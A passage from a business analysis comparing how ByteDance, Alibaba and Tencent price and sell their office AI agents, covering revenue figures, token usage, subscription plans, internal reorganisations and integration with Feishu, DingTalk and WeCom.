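ByteDance also said that its $4 billion exceeded the annualised revenue of all other Chinese model companies combined. 野生编辑部 collects the published and leaked figures for its main rivals: about $1 billion for Zhipu, $400 million to $500 million for DeepSeek, more than $300 million for Moonshot and over 8 billion yuan for Alibaba. They total roughly 20 billion yuan, which is less than ByteDance's $4 billion, even though Alibaba's figure includes some revenue that isn't from models. OpenAI's annualised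 revenue was about $25 billion in the middle of the year, six times ByteDance's.

The growth of Volcano Engine, its cloud business, explains how ByteDance came to focus on selling AI to businesses. In June, Volcano Engine's models processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day, over ten times as many as a year before. *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026) reports that Volcano Engine had 49.5% of China's market for models sold through the public cloud, and more than 1.1 million business and individual developers.

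The token count is a poor guide to sales because it includes ByteDance's internal use and Doubao's free answers. Dividing $4 billion a year by 180 trillion tokens a day gives about 0.4 yuan per million tokens. Outside customers probably pay more than that on average, since nobody pays for many of the tokens in the count.

Liang had said in June that selling model access was becoming one of ByteDance's basic businesses. Another reading of the reorganisation, then, is that office agents matter to ByteDance largely because they use so many tokens. 字母榜 similarly writes that Alibaba and Tencent both made office AI a top priority, while ByteDance treated it more as an extra service built on its models. If this is right, ByteDance could do well from office AI without selling the most seats.

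### What Doubao Work does

With the user's permission, Doubao Work can operate a computer across several programs. On Windows it does this in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. *豆包工作跳入AI办公“深水区”* (郑, 2026) reports that the user can keep working while the agent runs, and can pause it, take over or undo its steps.

People need that control because agents often fail at long jobs. 郑 cites SaaS-Bench, a benchmark of 106 business tasks that each run across several applications. Doubao 2.1 Pro, the model in Doubao's paid version, completed 1.9% of them from start to finish. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 43.9% of the checkpoints but completed only 3.8% of the tasks. These scores are dated because stronger models have come out since, but they show how quickly errors accumulate when each step depends on the previous one.

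The connection to Feishu should make office tasks quicker. eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026) reports that the agent can draw on Feishu documents, meeting notes and calendars. An agent can open a calendar as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking through menus, but it can make a mistake at each click. Feishu also has a command-line interface, which lets an agent request a calendar entry or change a table with a text command. The number of Feishu functions that agents can use this way rose from 247 in March to 767 in September.

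In September ByteDance added Doubao Work Partner, an agent for a whole team. According to DoNews' *豆包工作打出“团队Agent”牌，Workbuddy、千问会跟吗？*, the agent has its own Feishu account, so anyone in the company can add it to a group chat, invite it to a meeting or assign it a task. It follows the same permission rules as a human employee and keeps a record of past chats, documents and decisions, so a new colleague doesn't have to explain the project to it again. Administrators can cap its usage and check a log of everything it has done.

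ByteDance renamed this product "AI colleague" and opened it to business customers on 3 December. It can now connect to factory systems and customer databases as well as Feishu. 厚雪商业's *豆包开始卖AI同事* (2026) gives the example of a retail chain, where the agent could collect stock levels from each shop, spot likely shortages, draft the orders and send a manager only the decisions that need approval. ByteDance says more than 1,000 companies have connected it, including the drinks maker Genki Forest and Bosch China, but doesn't say how many pay for it or how much they use it.

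### What Doubao Work costs

ByteDance launched Doubao Work with a 30-day free trial, without announcing what it would charge afterwards. It later priced the team plan at 198 yuan per person per month. Usage also draws on credits, and ByteDance lists a multiplier for each model, so the same task uses more credits on some models than on others.

At the list price, a Doubao Work seat brings in 2,376 yuan a year, more than 20 times the roughly 100 yuan that Feishu earned per monthly user in 2025. About 1.3 million seats, equal to roughly 4% of Feishu's users, would match Feishu's entire 2025 revenue. This is probably the best commercial argument for combining the agent with the office app. These figures don't include discounts, however, and a seat costs ByteDance far more in computing than an ordinary Feishu account.

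Doubao itself has separate paid plans for individuals:

| Plan | Price per month | Allowance for heavy features | Price per standard allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | Limited | – |
| Standard | 68 yuan | At least 5 times the free plan | 68 yuan |
| Enhanced | 200 yuan | 4 times standard | 50 yuan |
| Premium | 500 yuan | 10 times standard | 50 yuan |

The heavy features include the office task mode, which also works on the free plan but with a lighter model, Doubao 2.1 Turbo. Students can get the standard plan for 38 yuan (新京报, *豆包专业版上线*, 2026). The premium plan costs 5,088 yuan for a year paid in advance (董, *500元一个月的豆包专业版贵不贵？*, 2026), or 6,000 yuan a year if paid monthly.

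These prices are low by American standards. The standard plan costs half as much as ChatGPT Plus, which is about 135 yuan a month. Morgan Stanley's analysts, whom 龙 cites, thought ByteDance had aimed the standard plan at creators and office professionals rather than at Doubao's mass audience. The bulk discount fits that view, because the enhanced and premium plans make sense only for people who use agents a lot.

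### Weak sales of Aily, and the 90% figure

ByteDance had tried to sell an office agent before. At the end of 2023, Feishu introduced Aily, which let companies build their own AI assistants. For a long time, Feishu's salespeople led with its database-like tables, and when they did pitch AI, the cheaper features sold much better than Aily. Many companies added an automatic meeting-notes service, which cost a little over 10,000 yuan a year (about $1,500), when they renewed their contracts. Few bought Aily, which cost from nearly 100,000 to nearly 300,000 yuan.

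One Feishu employee told 高 and 赵 that salespeople then began telling customers they would get no discount unless they bought AI.

Doubao had another problem besides its low number of paying users. 高 and 赵 report that video generation accounted for more than 70% of its usage in the first half of 2026, compared with about 15% for office tasks such as documents and presentations. They don't say how they measured usage. If they counted tokens or computing power, a fairly small number of people making videos could account for a large share. Doubao said the figures were considerably off but did not publish its own.

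If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens one part of ByteDance's case, because Doubao's huge audience helps an office product less if people mostly know Doubao as entertainment. 高 and 赵 describe that image as an obstacle to Doubao's move into office work.

ByteDance's best counter-evidence is that more than 90% of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter of 2026 bought its AI products at the same time. Aily could still be selling poorly, because the 90% covers any AI module, including the AI assistant and meeting notes, according to 智东西. A customer who spends 10,000 yuan on notes counts the same as one who spends 300,000 on Aily. The figure also leaves out existing customers, who are the large majority, and some of the new ones may have bought AI mainly to get the discount.

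The 90% figure does show that adding a cheap AI feature to a Feishu contract is easy, but Doubao Work is more expensive than it first appears. At 198 yuan per seat a month, covering 50 employees would cost a company about 119,000 yuan a year, which is already in Aily's price range.

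## Alibaba's case: sell office agents alongside its cloud services

Alibaba, like ByteDance, makes far more money from the computing behind AI than from office software. Its cloud business took in 61 billion yuan (about $9 billion) between July and September 2026, while DingTalk earned a little more than 4 billion yuan in all of 2025. So an office agent doesn't have to earn much by itself to be worth selling. Alibaba hopes companies will pay for the subscription and then use more of its cloud.

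### Owning everything from the chip to the office app

Chief executive Eddie Wu calls the strategy "full-stack AI", meaning that Alibaba owns every layer a customer needs:

- **Chips:** Alibaba's design unit, T-Head, had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026. More than 60% of them served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*.
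- **Cloud:** Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power and sells access to models. The research firm Omdia gave it 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, the largest share.
- **Models:** Developers had downloaded the Qwen models more than 3 billion times by August, by the count of Alibaba (2026).
- **Applications:** These include the Qwen chatbot, Qwen Office and DingTalk.

Wu argues that the layers help sell each other. The stronger Alibaba's models are, Wu says, "the more attractive and compelling all of these different offerings will be to customers".

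Suppose a factory buys 100 seats of Qwen Office at 198 yuan a month each, or about 238,000 yuan a year. When an employee asks the agent to compare supplier contracts, the agent sends the text to a Qwen model running on Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba has to cover only its own costs, while a seller that relied on other companies for models and computing would have to pay them out of the subscription. The factory might then move its contracts and stock records to Alibaba Cloud so the agent can use them, or have its programmers build tools with a Qwen model API.

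Only those later purchases add to what the factory pays, because its subscription already covers the tokens within its credit allowance. Any payment from Qwen Office to Alibaba Cloud for those tokens is a transfer within Alibaba.

Wu's target is more than $100 billion of annual revenue from cloud and AI within five years, according to 刘's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (2026). The broker China Merchants Securities International gives the date as 2030 and counts only sales to outside customers, according to a summary of its note in 金融界's *招商证券国际：续将阿里巴巴-W(09988)列为中国互联网行业首选股* (2026).

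Alibaba's cloud revenue in the September quarter, including sales to its own businesses, was about $36 billion at an annual rate. Reaching $100 billion in 2030 would take growth of roughly 30% a year, or somewhat more excluding internal sales, well below the 53% Alibaba has just reported. But the broker also reports that Alibaba lowered its forecast for cloud growth in the fiscal year starting in April 2027, from more than 50% to between 30% and 45%, because a new US rule had made computing power abroad scarce. Alibaba kept the 2030 target and is relying partly on T-Head's next chip, the Zhenwu V900, due in commercial use in early 2027.

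Subscriptions to Qwen Office can contribute very little to Wu's target. A million seats at the list price would bring in about 2.4 billion yuan a year, or 1% of cloud revenue at the September quarter's rate, though they would increase DingTalk's 2025 revenue by roughly half. Office agents would contribute to the target mainly if they led customers to buy more cloud services.

### Cloud growth came before Qwen Office

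The June figures below come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The September figures are from 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*, except the last one, which is from 證券時報's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026).

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, including T-Head | 48.4 billion yuan | 61.0 billion yuan |
| Growth on a year earlier | 45% | 53% |
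| Growth in sales to outside customers | 45% | 64% |
| Revenue from AI-related products | 12.4 billion yuan | 17.9 billion yuan |
| Revenue of AI Labs and Applications | 3.3 billion yuan | 4.4 billion yuan |

AI-related products are the fastest-growing part of Alibaba's cloud business. Their revenue rose 45% in one quarter and has at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. Annualized, it is now about 72 billion yuan ($11 billion), well above the $4 billion that ByteDance reported for its large-model business in July. But the two figures probably measure different things, because Alibaba's seems to include a lot of revenue from computing power rented to companies that train and run their own AI, as well as sales of its own models.

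Qwen Office can't have caused much of this growth. Cloud revenue was already growing at its fastest pace in 22 quarters before the product opened to the public on 3 August. *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026) reports that Alibaba credited the September quarter's growth to AI labs and customers in the internet, car, robotics, finance and biotech industries. Those customers may use office agents too, but Alibaba didn't give that as a reason.

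Alibaba's spending is better evidence that it believes its own argument. Its capital spending rose 75% in the June quarter, and Alibaba said this was partly because it had bought more ordinary processors, expecting customers to use more agents. Agents need these processors to open files and run programs between calls to the model. The processors can support agents of any kind, including those that customers build themselves, so the investment doesn't depend on Qwen Office selling well.

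Alibaba has published much less about Qwen Office itself. In its June results, it described the product, under its English name QwenWork, as its flagship agent for work and DingTalk as "a natural gateway" to business customers. In November Alibaba added that Qwen Office had been widely adopted across industries and that version 2.0 would serve teams and organisations as well as individuals, according to *阿里2027财年第二季度财报* (杨, 2026). The day before, Tencent and ByteDance had published daily users and annualised revenue for their agents. The best public figure for Qwen Office is QuestMobile's estimate of more than 46.7 million monthly users.

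Alibaba reports Qwen Office's revenue under AI Labs and Applications, along with revenue from its model labs and the Qwen chatbot. This group's revenue rose by 1.1 billion yuan in the quarter when Qwen Office opened and the chatbot added paid plans. Even if the whole increase had come from Qwen Office, it would have equalled less than 2% of cloud revenue.

### How three rival agents became Qwen Office

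By the spring of 2026 Alibaba had three teams building office agents. QoderWork, built by the team behind the coding tool Qoder, ran on the user's desktop. DingTalk's Wukong was for companies, and MuleRun, a start-up inside Alibaba Cloud, worked in a web browser.

MuleRun's founder, Chen Yusen, had started a cybersecurity company at 22 and joined Alibaba after it bought the company in 2023. Wu left him free to experiment. According to 高 and 赵, MuleRun began as a marketplace where people could create and buy agents, but very few people could build a good one. Chen's team then tried a service that offers many AI models in one place and a workplace chat tool similar to Slack. The model service still brings in several hundred thousand dollars a month. In early 2026, the team turned to building its own agent.

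One person involved said the three teams felt almost no pressure from outside the company but a great deal from each other. All three needed Alibaba Cloud's salespeople, so they spent a lot of time eating and drinking with them. Managers judged the teams by annualised revenue, which some teams found ways to inflate.

The contest ended sooner than planned. In June Alibaba removed DingTalk's chief executive, Chen Hang, after an internal management dispute became a public controversy. Chen Yusen took over and began combining Wukong and MuleRun in his first week. Because Wukong still had many users, he kept it running but replaced its harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of a job, with one from Anthropic's Claude Code. Wukong worked noticeably better with the new harness.

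That improvement complicates the full-stack argument. Alibaba had its own chips, cloud and models, but it still needed an American company's design to make the part that turns a model into a useful agent work well.

In early July Alibaba added QoderWork to the merger. The QoderWork team was about two weeks from an important release and had planned to compete with Tencent's WorkBuddy for at least several more months. Instead, more than ten of its employees joined the new group, and some moved to DingTalk's headquarters in Hangzhou that evening. Because time was short, the first internal version of Qwen Office ran on MuleRun's technology, but the team soon rebuilt it on QoderWork's.

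The rivalry gave Alibaba a choice of technology, showed that the agent marketplace didn't work, and produced a leader who had already tried several products. But three teams did overlapping work and competed for the same salespeople. They also left behind separate groups of users whose data Alibaba had to move, and one person familiar with the company expected the clean-up to take several months.

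It is unclear whether Alibaba's internal rivalry is why it had fallen so far behind Tencent by June, because Tencent's business units had also rushed out competing agents. But Tencent started putting its resources behind WorkBuddy in March, while Alibaba let its units compete until the summer.

智东西 reports that Chen Yusen now runs both the Qwen Office agent and the DingTalk office app in a single division, and that Wu attends the division's important meetings. Alibaba has not put DingTalk under its consumer chatbot, whereas at ByteDance the head of Feishu reports to the head of Doubao.

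### How Qwen Office works with DingTalk

Alibaba did more than add AI to DingTalk. The big internet companies had found that adding AI to an existing app changed little, because the app's features and business model were already fixed. One DingTalk employee told 高 and 赵 that agents had made DingTalk, Feishu and WeCom previous-generation products. On this view, DingTalk is most useful to Alibaba because a new agent can draw on the records and working habits that DingTalk's customers have built up over the years.

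An agent needs a reliable way to operate DingTalk. On 30 July, four days before Qwen Office opened, DingTalk released command-line tools for developers and AI agents. The tools cover 18 areas of the app with more than 160 commands and 32 automated scripts, and they work the same way as Feishu's.

Suppose a manager wants to know why expense claims are taking so long. With suitable commands, the agent could do the job like this:

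1. It sends a command that fetches the claims still waiting for approval.
2. It passes the list to a Qwen model, which picks out the claims that are more than a week old and the people who need to approve them.
3. It drafts a reminder to each person and shows the drafts to the manager.
4. Once the manager agrees, it sends the messages through DingTalk chat.

Only the second and third steps need a language model. The others are ordinary software commands, which are cheap to run and either work or return an error. An agent that had to find every claim by clicking would use more tokens.

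DingTalk's 160 commands may not be directly comparable with the 767 functions that Feishu had opened to agents by September, because one command may do the work of several functions. More importantly, other developers' agents can use DingTalk's tools too, so the tools don't give Qwen Office much of an advantage over a rival agent that a customer has allowed into its account.

When Qwen Office opened in August, its connection to DingTalk was still basic. Version 2.0 does more to support shared work, where DingTalk's records of teams and permissions should help most.

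### Prices and the edition for online merchants

By November Alibaba was selling individuals a basic monthly pass at a list price of 28 yuan, compared with 78 and 158 yuan for its first personal plans and 198 yuan for a business seat.

Including Qwen Office in DingTalk's paid AI editions makes it easier to sell, because a customer renewing DingTalk doesn't have to approve a second product. It also makes demand for the agent harder to measure, since some customers may be paying for the other features and rarely use the agent.

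Qwen Office and Taobao have developed a separate edition for online merchants. It analyses a shop's sales data, organises its reports and produces marketing material. 晚点LatePost reports that Alibaba recently offered a free month of membership to everyone in China who works in e-commerce, whatever their job and whichever platform they sell on, including Taobao's competitors.

Merchants are a sensible group to start with because Alibaba already knows many of them through Taobao. A shop owner can also check whether a new advertisement raised sales, while the benefit of a better internal report is much harder to measure.

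There is also some evidence that merchants will pay Alibaba for AI. Accio, its AI tool for companies in international trade, had 100,000 paying business customers in the September quarter, double the previous quarter's number, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026). But Taobao merchants already have agents in Alibaba's shop-management system that can list products, run advertising and answer customers, so Qwen Office has to be useful enough beyond those to justify another payment.

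### Selling to cloud customers first, then to everyone

Alibaba Cloud requires its salespeople to sell its office agent, Qwen Office, alongside cloud services. They start with companies that already buy cloud services or use DingTalk, and concentrate on traditional manufacturers and large industrial groups. Alibaba therefore doesn't have to build a new sales force, and its salespeople may already know a customer's computer systems and who controls the budget.

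The weakness of this plan is that salespeople gain less from selling office agents than from selling cloud services. One Alibaba Cloud salesperson told 晚点LatePost that most customers they had approached about Qwen Office were still trying it out. The salesperson preferred to sell cloud resources or model access, which bring in more revenue for the same amount of time.

Alibaba may not mind if a customer buys cloud services instead of seats. But Wu's argument depends on the agent bringing in cloud sales, whereas this salesperson says existing cloud relationships lead companies to try the agent. Data showing that companies started with Qwen Office and later spent more on Alibaba Cloud would be more convincing. Alibaba has not published any, and after only four months it may be too early to do so.

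Alibaba is also trying to attract individual users. In August, 智东西 cited a Huxiu report that Alibaba's leaders wanted an AI platform for organisations, not a personal office tool, but by November Wu was telling colleagues to get more individuals using Qwen Office.

On Singles' Day, the 11 November shopping festival, Chen Yusen appeared on the livestream of Li Jiaqi, one of China's best-known online salespeople. They offered the 28-yuan monthly pass for 0.01 yuan. Customers bought 100,000 passes in half an hour, for about 1,000 yuan in total.

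Alibaba is also trying to reach students and young entrepreneurs. It has worked with a programming contest whose entrants must use Qwen Office to build something that works, and a public employment centre in Hangzhou is distributing prepaid token cards at 35 student business parks in a trial. Alibaba plans to spend about 400 million yuan advertising Qwen Office in the first half of 2027. That equals a year's revenue from about 168,000 business seats at the list price.

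Alibaba has a reasonable case for spending some of this money on individuals. An employee who learns to use Qwen Office at home may ask for it at work, and reaching her through a livestream costs far less than sending a salesperson to her employer. But the Singles' Day offer resembles the 25-yuan shopping vouchers that Alibaba gave chatbot users in February, and many of those users later used the app only occasionally. If one in 20 of the Singles' Day buyers renewed at full price, they would bring in 140,000 yuan a month, about as much as 700 business seats.

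## Tencent's case: charge for the work the AI does

ByteDance and Alibaba make most of their AI money from models and computing power, and an office agent helps them sell more of both. Tencent focuses more on what the agent itself can earn. On the company's results call of 18 November 2026, its president, Martin Lau, argued that its agent, WorkBuddy, could earn far more than Chinese business software usually has, because customers who give it more work pay more.

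### Why Lau changed his mind about business software

Tencent had long been wary of the Chinese market for business software. According to 卫夕指北, whose commentary quotes the call at length, Lau gave two reasons for now seeing it differently. AI services avoid software piracy, and WorkBuddy handles enough valuable tasks inside a company to make the whole package worth paying for.

Piracy mainly hurt programs that ran entirely on the customer's computer. A whole company could use one pirated copy for years without paying. WorkBuddy also has a desktop app, but a copy of it is of little use without an account, because the models that do the work run on servers.

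Lau's second reason depends on the range of jobs an agent can do. A meeting app is only useful for meetings, while one WorkBuddy account can draft a proposal, build a spreadsheet and analyse last month's sales. An employer who wouldn't pay for any one of these might pay for all of them together.

### The comparison with online games

Lau compared this with the history of online games. Tencent earned 47.6 billion yuan (about $7 billion) from games in China in the third quarter, according to its results announcement.

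Chinese game publishers first moved their games online, where a player needs an account and a pirated copy is worth little. Many then let people play for free and sold them items, such as weapons or costumes. In 钛媒体's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元*, Lau says that moving online solved piracy, and that free play with paid items opened a much larger pool of revenue because spending could "move up the demand curve".

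A publisher that charges 50 yuan for a game loses everyone who would pay only 20, and collects just 50 from a fan who would spend 5,000. If the game is free and items in it cost money, the first group can still play and the fan can spend as much as they like.

Tokens are WorkBuddy's version of the items. Lau said that some users already spend as much as 40,000 yuan (about $5,900) a month on them, about what Tencent would get from 200 enterprise seats at 198 yuan each. He contrasted this with older Chinese SaaS, whose sellers could only charge a fixed subscription. But Lau didn't say how many people spend this much or what they use the tokens for, so we can't infer much about a typical customer from this example.

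The comparison is weaker on costs. Each extra sale of a costume costs a publisher almost nothing, whereas every token needs computing power. Heavy users are therefore only worth having if they pay more than their tokens cost.

The buyers also differ. Players spend their own money for fun, whereas an employer pays for what its employees use and wants the same work done for less. According to 郑, the retailer Suning, for example, uses WorkBuddy's monitoring tools to study how the agent carried out its tasks, then adjusts the agent's instructions and the choice of model.

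### Free use, subscriptions and extra tokens

The pricing has three steps:

1. **A free tier** lets people try WorkBuddy and find out what it can do.
2. **A subscription** gives regular users a monthly allowance of credits. The top personal plan costs 700 yuan a month and comes with 50,000 credits.
3. **Extra tokens** are for heavy users who need more than their allowance.

Stronger models also use up credits faster. At the prices in 广州日报's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026), a job that costs 100 yuan on the full Hy4 would cost 5 yuan on Hy4 Flash if it used the same number of tokens.

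On the call, Alex Yao of JPMorgan asked whether this cheap use would pull down the average price of a token. Lau replied that Tencent offers Flash to win customers and the stronger models to make money from them. A customer might start with simple jobs on Flash, come to rely on the agent, and then pay for Hy4 when a job is too hard for Flash.

Early figures give some reason to take Yao's question seriously. *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用* (乐天, 2026) reports that WorkBuddy users called Flash ten times as often on its first day as they had called the preview version of Hy4 on its first day. If the preview cost the same as the final Hy4 and the calls were of similar length, ten times the use at one-twentieth of the price would bring in half as much money. WorkBuddy had also gained users between the two launches, which makes the increase look bigger than it was.

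Some evidence supports Lau's side too. When the full Hy4 arrived in WorkBuddy on 4 November, so many users hit their limits on the first day that Tencent expanded capacity tenfold. People wanted the stronger model, though Tencent hasn't said how many paid for more use of it.

Most of WorkBuddy's work still seems to be free or very cheap. At November's rate of revenue, Tencent earned only about 0.09 yuan for every million of WorkBuddy's 100 trillion daily tokens.

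### A worked example

A hypothetical company with 20 employees shows what Tencent hopes to gain from charging by use. Fifteen use the agent now and then for free, four use it every day, and one analyst has it work through large datasets for hours at a time. The daily users each need 200 yuan of tokens a month, and the analyst needs 5,000 yuan. Computing costs Tencent half of what it charges for tokens, plus 10 yuan a month for each free user.

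| Per month | Fixed fee of 198 yuan a seat | Payment by use |
|---|---|---|
| 15 occasional users | 0 (the company buys them no seats) | 0 (free tier) |
| 4 daily users | 792 yuan | 800 yuan |
| 1 analyst | 198 yuan | 5,000 yuan |
| **Tencent's revenue** | **990 yuan** | **5,800 yuan** |
| Tencent's computing cost | 2,900 yuan | 3,050 yuan |

With a fixed fee and no limit on use, Tencent would lose 1,910 yuan a month on this company, making 392 yuan on the daily users but losing 2,302 yuan on the analyst. When it charges by use, the analyst becomes its best customer. The 15 occasional users cost it a little, but any of them might become a daily user.

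Nearly all the gain depends on the company agreeing to spend 5,000 yuan a month on one person's tokens. If it caps this spending at 500 yuan, Tencent's revenue falls to 1,300 yuan and the analyst goes back to doing most of the work by hand.

Tencent combines a fixed fee with payment by use, and its business prices look more like ordinary SaaS than Lau's argument suggests. An enterprise seat at 198 yuan includes only 2,000 credits, which would cost 28 yuan at the rate of the 700-yuan personal plan. If a credit buys the same amount of work in both plans, about 170 of the 198 yuan is a fixed fee for other things, such as security, monitoring and administrators' controls. Companies start paying by use, as Lau described, only when their staff exceed their allowance of credits.

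### Why stopping piracy doesn't create a budget

Running a service online stops people from copying it but doesn't give them a reason to buy it. Tencent Meeting, for example, is an online service that has been on sale for seven years, so piracy can't explain much about its revenue. Yet Lau said that WorkBuddy's annualised revenue, just over $500 million, was already more than double Tencent Meeting's, which puts Tencent Meeting's at roughly $250 million or less. DingTalk and Feishu are also online services, and their revenue was modest too.

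Companies also have a legal way to avoid paying Tencent. Many of the models in WorkBuddy are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run them. A company with its own engineers and chips could combine one of these models with a free agent such as OpenClaw. That would be too much trouble for most small firms, but a large firm with a big monthly token bill might well consider it.

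So Tencent's case depends mostly on Lau's second reason. Companies will pay only if the agent's work is worth more to them than it costs. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, makes this argument to customers in terms of return on investment. 时代财经's *如何保持在AI生产力赛道的领先身位？* (2026) describes how Tang wants to lower the cost by making data centres, cloud services and tokens cheaper, and raise the return by letting the agent use more of a company's records and its knowledge of who works with whom. Tencent says an upgrade to the software its agents run on has already cut companies' overall deployment costs by 70%.

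Charging by use can make it harder for a manager to get the money approved, even when the return is good. A seat fee is easy to put in an annual budget because the company knows it in advance, but a token bill can jump when one employee finds a new use for the agent.

Tencent seemed in no hurry to settle the question. Around the end of October, Tang told reporters that the company had not yet given the WorkBuddy team a clear revenue target.

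### From a weekend project to the company's priority

WorkBuddy started without a business plan, and its pricing came later. Four people from the team behind CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding tool, built it over a weekend in January. According to 高 and 赵, the group had struggled to survive the year before, and members had spent weeks in a customer's office solving its problems to win the contract.

Reusing CodeBuddy's technology let the team work quickly, and its boss, Liu Yi, had colleagues across Tencent test the product before the public launch. The non-technical employees who used it every day were much more like the customers Tencent wanted than programmers were.

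Tencent fully launched WorkBuddy on 9 March. By May it had made the team a separate department of Tencent Cloud, promoted Liu, and moved the staff into its main building. From June, Tencent moved more and more resources to WorkBuddy, and services such as WeChat Pay, QQ Mail and Tencent News connected to it. TechNode's *Tencent reportedly makes WorkBuddy a top strategic AI priority* (2026) adds that WorkBuddy received more advertising and computing power. Once WorkBuddy was clearly succeeding, Tencent lowered the priority of its other AI products, according to 华尔街见闻.

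Tencent also had a technical reason to back it. Yao Shunyu, who leads the company's work on large models, had helped develop well-known methods for building agents and had worked on agents at OpenAI. Yao proposed a shared system on which all of Tencent's businesses could train models, with data from real use used to improve the company's main models. An agent that millions of people use for office work is a good source of such data, so users may be valuable to Tencent even if they never pay.

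In November Lau cited the WorkBuddy team as an example of what Tencent could achieve by moving people from existing businesses to new ones. 澎湃新闻 reported that Lau described the team on the call as only six or seven months old, which doesn't count the time its members had spent on CodeBuddy.

### A plain interface and a choice of models

WorkBuddy users type what they want into a single chat window, and the agent works out the steps. The designers replaced programmers' terms with plainer ones, so an agent is called an "expert" and MCP, a standard way of connecting a model to other software, is called a "connector". 高 and 赵 credit this simplicity with much of WorkBuddy's early success, which came when many Chinese workers were anxious about falling behind on AI. But WorkBuddy also launched early and was heavily advertised, so it's hard to tell how much the design contributed.

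Tencent aimed its advertising at the same broad audience. ByteDance and Alibaba had mostly promoted their business products in airports, where managers would see them, while Tencent covered subway trains with ads. One Feishu employee compared Tencent's approach to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside.

An employee can start using WorkBuddy without asking their company to change any of its systems. In *决战在即*, 黄 (2026) sees this as the main difference from ByteDance, which starts with the workspace a whole company shares. Tencent first tries to make individuals more productive on their own computers and hopes to win over the organisation later. This suits pricing by use, because a few enthusiastic employees can start spending before the company makes a big decision. But an agent on one person's computer has less information about the rest of the company.

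Tencent also lets customers choose outside models, including Kimi and DeepSeek. In 界面新闻's *对话腾讯汤道生* (2026), Tang calls this openness WorkBuddy's advantage. If another company releases a better model, Tencent can add it and keep the customer. Lau said WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of almost every open-weight model in China.

When WorkBuddy uses an outside company's model through its API, Tencent has to pass part of the revenue on to that company. The revenue figure Lau gave is from before such payments. ByteDance has also begun to offer outside models, so Tencent's openness to them is less distinctive than it was.

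Since September, outside developers have also been able to add to WorkBuddy. Its platform now offers more than 200,000 reusable skills, according to 刘. Tencent still has to work out how to share revenue with its partners.

### Buddy One

Tencent already had separate products for meetings, documents, storage and notes, and people who moved between them often had to upload the same files and explain the same background again. On 29 October it launched Buddy One, which connects these products through one account:

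- **Search:** WorkBuddy can look through a user's Tencent Docs files, meeting records and ima, an app for collecting and organising knowledge, if the user gives permission. Its answers list their sources.
- **Credits:** The same credits work in WorkBuddy, Tencent Docs, ima and Tencent's online storage drive.
- **Storage:** Files and finished work go to one drive, where other apps and agents can use them later.
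- **Agent software:** Tencent is building WorkBuddy's harness into Docs, ima and the drive, so that people can give an agent jobs without leaving those apps.

Linking an account is free. The paid personal plan, at 700 yuan, used to cover only WorkBuddy and now also includes premium versions of Tencent Meeting and Tencent Docs. Subscribers get more products for the same price, and shared credits let them use their allowance across more of those products. Both changes should help Tencent sell tokens, although the bundle makes it harder to know which product people are paying for.

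For decades, people have written a file, sent it to colleagues and passed new versions back and forth. Tang expects agents to lead companies to completely redesign this process. Tang also suggested that if people get used to handling their meetings in WorkBuddy, Tencent might one day reconsider whether it needs a separate Tencent Meeting app. This is hypothetical for now, and Tencent doesn't plan to push anyone to switch.

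Buddy One is also unfinished. So far it mostly provides the shared account, search, credits and storage. Tencent is still working on shared memory, which would let an agent in one app remember what the user did in another.

### WeCom keeps control of its chats

The most useful information about a company's work is often in its staff's messages, which many Tencent customers keep in WeCom. One Tencent employee told 刘 that the chief executive, Ma Huateng, wants every system in the company to connect to WorkBuddy. WeCom has connected, but it has kept its own AI assistant, Dayuan, which works alongside WorkBuddy.

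When an employee sends WorkBuddy a job in WeCom, the agent can use the messages, documents and meetings the company has authorised, then send back the result. A separate WeCom agent handles chat records and passes information to WorkBuddy only with full authorisation.

If a salesperson asks WorkBuddy to prepare for a client call, it might find the contract and the last meeting's notes by itself, but have to go through WeCom's agent to retrieve what a colleague promised the client in a chat. Without permission, the briefing would omit that promise.

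Tencent has good reason to be careful. An employee can decide to share their own notes, but a chat also contains other people's words. In WeCom, many of those people are customers writing from their personal WeChat accounts, who may not know that an AI agent could read their messages. Losing their trust could damage WeChat, which is worth far more to Tencent than WorkBuddy.

The arrangement leaves Tencent with two assistants in one app, while Feishu and DingTalk build theirs directly into the chat window. It also limits what Tencent gains from owning WeCom, since WorkBuddy depends on another Tencent product for some of the information that would make it most useful.

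Customers also set limits. C&S Paper, which makes tissues and other household paper, had opened nearly 1,300 WorkBuddy accounts by 10 October but hadn't given the agent access to its core database. Instead, it built a separate store of selected data for WorkBuddy, and each employee's role determines what the agent can see there.

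## Whether owning an office app is an advantage

WorkBuddy already led its Chinese rivals by August 2026, two months before Tencent added it to the contact list in WeCom, its office app. It is therefore unclear what ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent gain from owning such an app.

On one view, owning an office app is a big advantage. Feishu, DingTalk and WeCom already have customers and hold the documents, contacts, permissions and approval steps an agent needs. Shu Junliang, head of product research for Qwen Office, calls this material "enterprise context". According to Yicai Global's *China’s Office Agents Rivalry Shifts From Desktop to Enterprise Market*, the leading companies now compete more for this context than for visits to their apps.

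The DingTalk employee takes the other view, that all three apps belong to the previous generation and that adding AI to established apps changes little. 高 and 赵 base the second point on Douyin, Taobao, WeChat and the social app Xiaohongshu, which are all consumer products. *WorkBuddy 跑出来后，钉钉飞书放下了“入口”执念* (新立场, 2026) makes a better case about office apps. The AI features in these apps could summarise a meeting or write some text, but employees still had to agree on the task in a chat and then open the documents, spreadsheets and approvals themselves.

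This is a good argument that work will no longer start in the office app, but the app's records will be just as useful. The disagreement is mostly about who can use those records. If a customer can give any agent the same access to them, owning the app is worth much less.

### Preparing a client proposal

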